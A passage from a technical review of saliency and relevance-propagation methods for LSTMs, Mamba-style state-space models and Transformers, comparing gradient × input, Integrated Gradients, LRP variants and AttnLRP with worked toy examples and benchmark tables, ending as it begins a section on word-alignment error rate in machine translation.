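Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) stress in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that the LSTM was designed to give every input about the same error signal during training, whether it came first or last, when the forget gate is at or near 1. Ismail and colleagues are more pessimistic and derive a factor that also includes the output gate and the slope of tanh at every step. That seems to exaggerate the shrinking, because a signal that travels along the memory is multiplied by those two only once, at the end.

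The forget gates that shrink the gradient also scale down the stored content in the forward pass. So if the gradient shrinks only because of these gates, the network has discarded the word's content, and the low saliency score is correct.

A gate that is almost fully open or closed can hide a word's influence from the gradient. Each gate is a sigmoid function, whose slope at an output of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5, but only about 0.01 at 0.99. Suppose that reading "flights" sets a later input gate to 0.99, and that the gate would otherwise be at 0.01. Changing the embedding of "flights" slightly leaves the gate at about 0.99, so almost no gradient flows back through it. Removing the word, however, would close the gate and could change the prediction completely. The two tanh functions can hide a word's influence in the same way. For example, once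 a memory cell reaches 3, the slope of its tanh is about 0.01.

### Which of the two happens in trained LSTMs?

Ismail and colleagues made artificial sequences of 100 steps with 100 features each. All the values were random noise, but within a box of features they added 1 for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They trained networks to tell the classes apart, took the absolute gradients, and scored how well these overlapped with the input values, from 0 to 1. No network scored high, probably because the input values include the noise.

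| Position of the box | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With input-cell attention: accuracy | With input-cell attention: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| Steps 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| Steps 70–100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The early-box result is weak evidence against the gradient because the LSTM was close to guessing. It had not learned to use the box, so a map that shows nothing there may be right. The middle-box result is more troubling because the LSTM was nearly always correct, yet its gradients were concentrated in the last few steps, which contained only noise.

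This may be partly because an absolute gradient measures sensitivity. A small change at step 99 could actually affect the output more than the same change at step 50, even if only step 50 contains information about the class.

Ismail and colleagues' experiment with brain scans is better evidence that an LSTM's gradients can understate the importance of some features. Volunteers performed a task in the scanner and then rested, and the network had to identify the task from the scans. Networks trained only on the rest periods did no better than chance. Yet over 70% of the features that the LSTM's gradients ranked in the top tenth came from the rest periods, and removing that top tenth lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the features that a second network's gradients had ranked highest lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6%, which shows that it was relying on features its own gradients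 had ranked too low.

The second network used input-cell attention, the proposed remedy. At each step, the LSTM receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far instead of only the current one. This gives the gradient a short path from the last step to every input. The table shows that the maps improve, but the method requires designing and training a new network, so it cannot explain an existing LSTM.

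### Passing back relevance instead of a gradient

LRP changes the backward pass and leaves the network alone. It starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons below in proportion to what each contributed. For a weighted sum, a common version is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j,$$

where $z_i$ is the value of a lower neuron, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in the upper neuron $z_j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a neuron adds 3 and 1, its relevance splits three to one. Negative contributions can get negative relevance, so this version is not one of those that pass down only positive relevance and lose track of the output.

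At a tanh, LRP passes the relevance on unchanged instead of multiplying it by the slope. In the saturated network above, the full 0.995 therefore reaches the first word, whose gradient was practically zero.

LSTMs also multiply signals by gates, and the rule for sums does not cover products. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. For example, if a signal of 2 is multiplied by a gate of 0.5, the product is 1. Gradient × input assigns 1 to each, for a total of 2, which breaks conservation. The new rule assigns 1 to the signal and 0 to the gate. They argued that the gate already had its effect in the forward pass, where it determined how much of the signal got through.

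Other researchers had split the relevance equally or in proportion to the two values. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, compared these rules on a task with a known answer. They trained LSTMs with a single memory cell to read a sequence of numbers and add or subtract two of them, whose positions the input format revealed. A good attribution should give each of the two numbers a score that rises or falls in line with its value, and give nothing to the rest. These are the results for subtraction, averaged over 50 networks:

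| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| LRP, all to the signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| LRP, half to each | 0.077 | −0.289 | 42.3% |
| Deletion (input set to zero) | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |

Gradient × input did almost perfectly, so saliency does not always vanish in an LSTM. However, the test sequences had only 13 or 14 steps, and the network could solve the task by keeping a number in memory. Deletion did badly, perhaps because the networks had never seen a sequence with one of the two numbers missing. This is a problem for using deletion to check whether a gradient is right. Arras and colleagues also report in their book chapter that LRP did worse on the task in networks with more memory cells, possibly because these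 networks also stored numbers in their gates.

Gradients did less well on real sentences. Arras, Osman and colleagues used a bidirectional LSTM that sorted film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They removed up to three words per sentence, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how much accuracy fell. They set random removal at 0 and removal by deletion score at 100. On this scale, LRP with the signal rule reached 97, gradient × input 66 and the squared gradient norm 35, while splitting the relevance equally was no better than random.

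They also removed the lowest-scoring words from sentences that the network had misclassified, which should raise accuracy if those words were evidence against the correct class. The gradient norm did worse than random (−18). It is never negative, so it gives its lowest scores to words with little influence, such as "of" and "the".

### The same texts on recurrent and convolutional models

These experiments tested only recurrent networks, so they don't show whether recurrence is the cause. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained five networks on the same texts: a convolutional network, an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler network without a separate memory), and quasi-recurrent versions of the LSTM and GRU.

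The test documents were made by shuffling sentences from newsgroup posts on 20 topics and joining them in groups of ten. Each network then predicted the topic of each document. If it predicted "electronics", the word with the highest score should come from an electronics post. The table gives the share of documents in which the highest-scoring word came from a post on the predicted topic.

| Method | Convolutional | GRU | LSTM | Quasi-GRU | Quasi-LSTM |
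|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Gradient × input | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| LRP | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Random word | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Gradient × input matched LRP on the convolutional network, where the two are almost the same calculation, but scored 20 points lower than LRP on the LSTM. The gradient norm on the LSTM was barely better than choosing a word at random. The test is imperfect because an electronics post can contain sentences unrelated to electronics, but that affects all the methods and networks.

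Poerner and colleagues suspected saturation, because an LSTM's memory can grow to values where tanh is flat, while a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, where tanh is closer to a straight line. They were surprised that Integrated Gradients with 50 steps hardly helped the LSTM, and suggested that the method might need smaller steps. The tanh example above shows how steps can be too large.

In a second test, the networks predicted from the start of a sentence whether its verb would be singular or plural. When the LSTM was right, the gradient norm ranked the subject first in 63% of cases, gradient × input in 73% and LRP in 86%. Always choosing the word next to the verb would have scored 66%.

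### Words that act only through a gate

Arras and colleagues, who invented the signal rule, also found a weakness in it. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the final reward in a small game where a player walks along a line and collects coins, which count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. When they used the signal rule to explain the prediction for one game, the coins got relevance and the moneybag got none. In the network, the moneybag opened the input gate of a coin counter, and the rule assigns no relevance to gates. The moneybag did get relevance when they let some flow through the gates.

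Many words are like the moneybag, such as a negation that changes how a later adjective counts. The rule can still give such a word relevance if the word also contributes to a signal, and LRP often highlighted "not" in the film reviews. But neither a low LRP score nor a low gradient proves that a word was unimportant.

The problem is easier to see in networks built by hand. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four LSTMs directly, so the right explanation followed from the design. Two of them checked, without error, whether a string of letters contained certain pairs, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. One used counters, and the other imitated a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.

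An explanation for "acb" should mark the "a" and the "b". On the counter network, gradient × input marked both, but LRP left out the "a", whose only role was to make the later "b" count. On the finite-state network, both methods marked only the "b".

Hao then repeatedly removed the highest-scoring letter until no pair was left. The best possible method would have removed 42.7% of each string on average. On the counter network, Integrated Gradients came close at 47.5%, while gradient × input removed 65.7% and LRP 64.3%. On the finite-state network, all three removed about 95%, as did choosing letters at random, while deletion scores removed 52.6%.

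A third network predicted which closing bracket should come next in a string of brackets. Its tanh for new content was so saturated that every gradient method, including Integrated Gradients, returned zeros for every input. LRP correctly highlighted the bracket that needed closing.

LRP had a different problem on the fourth network, which checked whether a string had more a's than b's. After the network had read equal numbers of each, its memory was back at zero. LRP then had nothing to divide among those letters, so it gave them all a score of zero. This happened in 99.8% of test strings when the gates were strongly saturated. When Hao made the gates slightly less saturated, it happened in 6.5%, although the network's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

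The hand-built weights are extreme, and a trained LSTM may never saturate this completely. But the two pair-finding networks gave identical answers and needed different explanation methods, and someone with a trained network usually doesn't know which kind of computation it has learned.

### State-space models

Recurrence has returned in state-space models, which can process long texts more cheaply than Transformers because their cost grows in proportion to length. The best-known design is *Mamba* (2023). Its central step is

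$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the input to the layer at position $t$, and the network computes the matrices $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ from that input. In the later Mamba-2, as *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) describes it, $\bar{A}_t$ amounts to a single decay factor between 0 and 1.

The decay factor acts as a forget gate, so the same arithmetic of forgetting applies. But no tanh is applied between one state and the next, so the state itself cannot saturate as in the tanh example. A word can still have an effect by changing the matrices. Each matrix depends on the current input and not on the previous state, so an early word influences later matrices mainly through lower layers, which have already mixed information from different positions.

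Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, worked out where gradient × input breaks conservation in Mamba, and found three places:

- The activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$. At $x = 2$ its output is 1.76, but gradient × input assigns 2.18. They treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant in the backward pass, which restores 1.76.
- The recurrence. The gradient also flows through the matrices, which adds relevance that the output never contained. They treat the matrices as constants, much as the signal rule treats the gates of an LSTM.
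- The output gate, which multiplies the result of the recurrence by another function of the input. Gradient × input counts the product twice, so they halve it.

With these changes and similar ones for normalisation layers, one ordinary backward pass gives the scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the scores by removing information from the input, once from the lowest score up and once from the highest down, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's output. A larger gap is better, and random scores give about 0. On film reviews with the largest model (2.8 billion parameters), MambaLRP scored 1.157, Integrated Gradients 0.322, gradient × input −0.043 and SmoothGrad −0.675. SmoothGrad had scored 1.377 on the smallest model, so a method that does well on a small model may not do well on a larger one.

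The most important repair in MambaLRP was to the recurrence. Without it, the score on the smallest model fell from 1.978 to 0.577. This agrees with the LSTM experiments, where holding the gates constant also worked best. For Mamba's output gate, however, the best choice was to split relevance equally, which had been useless in LSTMs. Giving the gate no relevance lowered the score to 1.577, below the 1.721 obtained without repairing it at all. This is probably because Mamba's output gate is not confined to values between 0 and 1, so it can carry content of its own as well as control what passes.

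The moneybag problem probably applies here too. If a word matters only because it changes a decay factor, a method that treats decay factors as constants will assign no relevance to the word for that effect.

Despite the decay, MambaLRP can assign high scores to words far back in a text. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had the smallest model continue 127 documents of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the highest-scoring tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the document. When the model wrote the year of an album's release, MambaLRP gave high scores to dates much earlier in the text. Nobody knows which tokens should score highest in such a document, so they also hid a passkey among repeated filler sentences and asked a 2.8-billion-parameter model to retrieve it. The highest-scoring tokens were at the passkey's position.

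## Why do gradients mislead in Transformers, and can the backward pass be repaired?

In a Transformer, attention connects each position directly to all the earlier ones, so the gradient for an early word does not have to pass through a long chain of hidden states. It can still mislead, because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input words, and layer normalisation divides by a third. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) analyses how each operation affects gradient × input and proposes a repair that takes only a few lines of code.

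### Gradient × input at every layer

Gradient × input is usually calculated at the word embeddings, but the same calculation works anywhere in a network. If one component has inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, and $f$ is the model's output, we can define the relevance of each number as

$$R(x_i) = x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The chain rule connects the two:

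$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\, R(y_j).$$

This has the same form as an LRP rule, because each output hands its relevance down to the inputs below it. Gradient × input is therefore a version of LRP whose rules nobody chose deliberately, and Ali and colleagues could check those rules one component at a time. A component has conservation if its inputs receive the same total relevance as its outputs had:

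$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j R(y_j).$$

If every component satisfies this, the scores of the words add up to the model's output.

One can often predict whether gradient × input will conserve total relevance through a component by checking how the outputs change when all the inputs double. If the outputs also double, as in a ReLU or a linear layer without a bias, the total is conserved. If the outputs quadruple, as they do when a component multiplies one input by another, the total doubles as relevance passes back to the inputs. If the outputs stay the same, the total falls to zero. All three cases follow from Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Attention partly resembles the multiplication case, and layer normalisation is almost exactly the case where the outputs stay the same.

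### Attention adds relevance that the output never had

An attention head computes a query vector for the position that is looking and a key vector for each position it can look at. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by a constant, is a matching score. The softmax function converts the matching scores into attention weights, and the head outputs a weighted average:

$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(q_{i'j})}.$$

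Here $q_{ij}$ is the matching score between query position $j$ and key position $i$. A real head averages value vectors, which are a linear function of the $x_i$, so Ali and colleagues treat computing these vectors as a separate linear layer.

A word can affect the head's output in three ways: through the content that goes into the average, through its key, and through the query if the word is at the position that is looking. Gradient × input adds up all three. The content alone already accounts for the whole relevance of the output, and the keys and the query each add something on top. Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 gives the size of the excess:

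$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j}, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The $x'_j$ are the vectors that supply the queries. $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between the matching scores and the content, with each position weighted by its attention. The covariance enters once through the keys and once through the query, hence the factor of 2. Ali and colleagues state the result for centred inputs, but each extra term in their derivation is a covariance even without that assumption.

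The last term is positive when words that match the query well also raise the model's output more than other words do. It can also be negative, and relevance then disappears. It is unlikely to be exactly zero, because the head computes the matching scores from the same vectors that supply the content.

A toy attention head shows how large the error can be. Suppose that in "The flights the airline was canceling", the position of "canceling" attends only to "flights" and "airline". Each word's vector is a single number, 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and the query is also 1. The matching scores are then 1 and −1, the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and the head outputs 0.762, which is mostly plural. The covariance is 0.420. The gradient × input attributions sum to $0.762 + 2 \times 0.420 = 1.602$, more than twice the output.

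Scores can also have the wrong sign. "Airline" gets a score of 0.091, as if it supported the plural. Moving its vector further from zero makes its content more singular but also weakens its match with the query, and the second effect is slightly larger. A model has many heads with different covariances, so the explanation overstates the contribution of some heads and understates that of others.

### Layer normalisation removes almost all of it

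Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a vector and divides by its standard deviation:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A learned scaling usually follows, but it does not affect the argument. Ali and colleagues' Proposition 3.2 says that

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i).$$

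If the variance is 1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, the bracket is about 0.00001, so about one part in 100,000 of the relevance remains.

This happens because layer normalization removes the scale of its input. Doubling the input vector doubles both the numerator and the standard deviation, so the output stays almost the same. The dot product of the gradient and the input vector is therefore nearly zero, and it would be exactly zero if $\epsilon$ were zero.

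The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose "flights" has contributed (3, 0) to the vector at the last position and "airline" has contributed (0, 4). A simplified normalisation divides their sum, (3, 4), by its length, 5, and the model's output is the first number of the result, 0.6. The gradient of the output with respect to the sum is (0.128, −0.096). Gradient × input therefore gives "flights" a score of 0.384 and "airline" a score of −0.384. These scores add up to zero, although the output is 0.6.

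How much damage this does to a whole model depends on where the normalisation layers are. Transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. In BERT, a widely used Transformer for classifying text, normalisation comes after each addition, so all the relevance passes through it. In GPT-2 and Llama, the skip connections bypass most of the normalisation layers, but not the last one, just before the logits.

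### Holding two factors constant

The repair is to pretend, during the backward pass only, that the attention weights and the normalising factor are fixed numbers:

1. Run the model as usual, so the prediction does not change.
2. In every attention head, mark the weights $p_{ij}$ as constants.
3. In every normalisation layer, mark $\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$ as a constant.
4. Run the backward pass and compute gradient × input at the embeddings.

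In PyTorch, a neural network library, steps 2 and 3 each require a call to `detach`, which stops gradients from flowing through a quantity. Both operations are then linear in the inputs that still carry gradients, so doubling those inputs doubles the outputs, and the total is conserved. In the toy head, "flights" gets 0.881 and "airline" gets −0.119, which sum to 0.762. In the toy normalisation, "flights" gets 0.6 and "airline" gets 0. This method treats attention weights the way the signal rule for LSTMs treats gates.

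Ali and colleagues first checked whether the scores sum to the model's output in real models. They plotted the sum against the output for a Transformer that classified film reviews and another that classified handwritten digits. With the repair, the points were close to the diagonal. The small differences probably came from the biases in linear layers, which contribute to the output but are not assigned to any input. With plain gradient × input, the sum did not match the output, and for the digits the two were almost anticorrelated.

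They then tested the rankings in two ways. One test started from a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens, restored the words from the highest score down, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. The other replaced words with "unknown" tokens from the smallest absolute score up, and measured the squared change in the output, which should stay low. These are the results on two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB:

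| Scores | Restoring, SST-2 (higher is better) | Restoring, IMDB | Removing, SST-2 (lower is better) | Removing, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Attention weights, last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Constant attention only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
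| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

In both tests, the full repair was the best method on all nine datasets, seven of which were text. Most of the gain came from the normalisation repair. Holding attention constant on its own helped little, and it made results on the restoring test slightly worse for IMDB. Plain gradient × input also did much better than random, even though its scores don't add up to the model's output, because these tests depend on the ranking of the scores, not their total.

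The repair makes the backward pass faster because there is less to compute. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per review, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient × input. However, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues' code, applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks and not to the activation functions of the feedforward layers.

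### Rescaling the relevance instead

Researchers had tried LRP on Transformers before. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to identify which heads of a translation model mattered, so it traced relevance only to the heads, not to the input words. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) proved in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that the usual LRP calculation breaks conservation wherever a network multiplies two computed matrices, as attention does.

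They also found that relevance scores can become very large at skip connections, even though the total is conserved. If a skip connection adds 1,001 and −1,000, the result is 1. Dividing a relevance of 1 in proportion to these inputs gives 1,001 to one and −1,000 to the other. Scores of that size far outweigh the others, and they can grow again at the next layer.

Chefer and colleagues' answer was to rescale the relevance after each such step, so that the two sides together receive the correct total and neither gets more than all of it. They then multiplied the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, averaged over the heads, and combined the layers by matrix multiplication:

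$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{E}_h\big[(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)})^+\big], \qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)} \bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}.$$

Here $A^{(b)}$ contains the attention weights of layer $b$, $\nabla A^{(b)}$ their gradients and $R^{(b)}$ their relevance. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. Attention rollout, an older method, multiplies only the averaged attention weights, so it gives the same map whichever class or word is being explained. Including the gradients makes the map depend on that choice. But because the method discards negative products, it can never mark a word as evidence against a prediction, and its final scores no longer sum to the output.

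A later version by the same group dropped the relevance and used only attention weights and gradients. It scored 0.821, below plain gradient × input, in Ali and colleagues' restoring test on SST-2. But in *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), it explained a larger model's next-word predictions better than the constant-attention rule did.

### Should a word get credit for directing attention?

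Achtibat and colleagues objected mainly to treating the attention weights as constants. The model computes those weights by comparing queries with keys, and this comparison is part of how it reaches its answer. If we hold the weights constant, queries and keys get no relevance. In the toy head, "canceling" supplies the query and gets a score of 0. Yet changing the query from 1 to 0 would make the two attention weights equal and lower the output from 0.762 to 0. As in the moneybag example, a word gets no relevance if it acts only by changing what the network does with other words.

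Their method, AttnLRP, sends relevance through the weights in three steps. At the product of attention weights and values, it gives half the relevance to each, as MambaLRP does at Mamba's output gate. It then takes the weights' half back through the softmax to the matching scores:

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(p_i) - p_i \sum_k R(p_k)\Big).$$

Finally, it splits the relevance of each matching score equally between query and key. It handles layer normalisation as Ali and colleagues' repair does, and Achtibat and colleagues derived the same rule separately.

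By design, AttnLRP does not strictly conserve relevance at the softmax step. If all the matching scores are zero, the softmax still outputs equal weights, so some of the attention would be there whatever the words were. Achtibat and colleagues treat that part as a bias and assign it to no word. Earlier versions of LRP forced all the relevance onto the matching scores. When they tried this on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the relevance scores ran from about $-10^{15}$ to $10^{15}$ and the heat map looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or constant attention, the relevance scores stayed between −4 and 4.

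The three treatments give the toy head different explanations:

| Treatment | "flights" | "airline" | "canceling" (query) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1.091 | 0.091 | 0.420 | 1.602 |
| Constant attention | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0 | 0.762 |
| AttnLRP | 0.493 | −0.007 | 0.105 | 0.591 |

AttnLRP gives the query some credit, though much less than the 0.762 that the output would lose without it.

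Achtibat and colleagues tested Llama 2 by measuring the gap between the results of removing the lowest-scoring tokens first and removing the highest-scoring tokens first, as in the Mamba experiments. A larger gap is better.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
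| Attention weights with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP, constant attention | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Plain gradient × input was hardly better than random here, although it had done reasonably well on Ali and colleagues' smaller classifiers. Both forms of LRP did far better, and AttnLRP performed best.

It is less certain that the treatment of attention explains AttnLRP's lead. Achtibat and colleagues also had two models answer questions about a passage and counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer. On Mixtral, the rate was 96% for AttnLRP and 50% when attention was treated as constant. On Flan-T5, the rates were 94% and 91%. They link the large gap on Mixtral to parts outside attention, where the model multiplies signals in its feedforward layers and uses a softmax to route each token to a few specialised subnetworks. They describe Flan-T5,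 where the gap was small, as having only standard attention layers.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defended constant attention. It compared scores from constant attention and AttnLRP with deletion scores, which come from hiding one token at a time, on a BERT classifier. On SST, another version of the short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 with constant attention and 0.22 with AttnLRP. On the longer IMDB reviews, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Switching off the softmax step in one layer at a time helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment was sometimes more useful in the early ones.

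They attribute this to the softmax step, which relies on a local slope. When several matching scores are large but similar, the attention weights look flat and the slope is a poor guide to the effect of removing one word. The extra relevance that AttnLRP sends to queries and keys may then go to the wrong words. The practical reply to the objection is that treating attention as constant does leave something out, but a poor estimate of the missing part can be worse than none.

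You et al. also showed that splitting products equally makes the scores depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. For example, if a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the 4 gets half the relevance, 12, and the 2 and the 3 get 6 each. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. The function is the same, and setting any of the three numbers to zero removes all 24. In a small image classifier with attention but no softmax, AttnLRP's scores for two equivalent arrangements correlated at only 0.79. Treating attention as constant avoids the equal split, but the choice of which factor to hold constant is also somewhat arbitrary.

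The deletion scores that You and colleagues used as a benchmark measure the effect of removing one word, and they are evidently a poor guide to removing several. When the team removed many words in order from IMDB reviews, as Achtibat and colleagues had done, ranking the words by deletion score gave a gap of only 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for constant attention. On SST, the same test slightly favoured AttnLRP over constant attention, by 0.83 to 0.79, even though AttnLRP's correlation with the deletion scores was less than half as high.

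Neither rule wins everywhere. Arras, Puri and colleagues compared them on a grammatical task and found that AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2, for reasons they could not identify. They also made it much easier to try both. AttnLRP's original software replaces the backward calculation of every layer, but they proved that its softmax rule is simply gradient × input applied to the softmax. To split a product $z$ equally, one can rewrite it as

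$$\hat{z} = 0.5\, z + [0.5\, z]_{\text{constant}},$$

which leaves its value unchanged and halves its gradient. AttnLRP then also needs only one ordinary backward pass with a few quantities held constant. This ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the original software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a small Llama model.

### Where the rules stand now

Researchers now treat layer normalisation in a standard way but still differ on attention. *Playing the network backward* (2026) divides current methods for image Transformers into those that hold the attention weights constant and those that, like AttnLRP, propagate relevance through the softmax. *HiLRP* (2026), also for image Transformers, builds on AttnLRP but holds attention constant and adds a guard against normalisation wiping out the relevance. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) holds the normalising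 factor constant but uses the ordinary gradient through attention, which brings back the covariance term.

Some of the strongest evidence for the repair comes from experiments on the network's internal components. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) studied sentences of the form "Then, B and A went to the shop. B gave a book to", where the model should predict A. They replaced one component's activity with its value from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles, and recorded how the output changed. They then predicted these changes from a single backward pass. For the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Large, predictions from ordinary gradients had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured changes. When the backward pass treated attention weights and normalising factors as constants, and used similar rules for activation functions, the correlation was 0.956.

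This result is more direct than a word-deletion test, because both sentences used in the replacement are normal English. But it concerns components rather than input words, and it does not show which of the changed rules mattered most. Jafari and colleagues found smaller gains for attention-layer outputs and suggested that attention needs more careful rules.

Other work fills gaps that neither rule addresses. A Transformer needs information about word order, which usually comes from a positional encoding that changes the vectors according to each word's position. *Revisiting LRP* points out that earlier LRP methods ignored this information, which also violates conservation, because part of the output may depend on a word's position rather than its identity. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches LRP rules to elementary operations, such as additions and products, so researchers don't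 have to derive new rules for each architecture.

### Scores that add up can still be wrong

Conservation is an axiom that people choose because it seems reasonable to require of an explanation. It fixes the total attribution but does not determine how it should be divided among the words, so a method that assigned the entire output to the first word of every sentence would satisfy it perfectly.

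Integrated Gradients satisfies conservation by design, yet in experiments by You and colleagues its scores were almost uncorrelated with the deletion scores on the two sets of reviews (−0.05 and 0.00). AttnLRP did much better, even though it lets biases absorb some of the relevance.

The normalisation example illustrates the same point about the repair. Removing the contribution of "airline" changes the vector from (3, 4) to (3, 0), so its length falls from 5 to 3 and the output rises from 0.6 to 1.

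| Score | "flights" | "airline" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| Constant normalising factor | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Deletion | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The repaired scores add up to the output and are exactly right about "flights", but they miss that "airline" lowered the output by making the vector longer. Plain gradient × input scores do not add up to the output, yet the score for "airline" is close to the true effect of removing it. The case for holding the factor constant therefore has to rest on experiments such as those of Ali and colleagues, where doing so improved the rankings on every dataset.

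A theorem also limits what axioms can guarantee. An attribution method is linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of its explanations of each. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that methods with both linearity and conservation, including Integrated Gradients, can fail to beat random guessing when used to infer how a model responds to changes near a given input.

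Arora and colleagues instead train a ranking of a model's internal components directly, by repeatedly replacing the lower-ranked ones and adjusting the ranking to preserve the model's behaviour. On a benchmark of four language models, this method significantly outperformed every method they compared it with, including AttnLRP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input. However, it had an advantage because the ranking was trained on the same kind of replacement that the benchmark measures. It also needs many passes through the model, while the repaired gradient needs only one.

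## Do saliency scores recover word alignments in machine translation?

Unlike most language tasks, machine translation has reference answers for checking attributions. When a model translates "green" as "verde", any bilingual reader can tell which source word the translation came from, and people have marked such links by hand for hundreds of sentences. Researchers can therefore test a saliency method simply by linking each translated word to the source word with the highest score and comparing these links with the human ones.

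### Alignment error rate

A word alignment is a set of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. The links are easy to draw between "the green witch arrived" and "llegó la bruja verde". Idioms, free translations and function words with no clear counterpart are harder to align, so annotators use two kinds of link. A good alignment must contain the sure links and may contain the possible links. Every sure link also counts as possible.

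If $A$ is the set of predicted links, $S$ the set of sure links and $P$ the set of possible links, the alignment error rate is

$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

Suppose a method predicts four links for a sentence that has three sure links. Two of the predicted links are sure, and three are possible (those two and one more). The AER is then $1 - (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 2/7$, or 28.6%. A method that predicted exactly the sure links would score 0.

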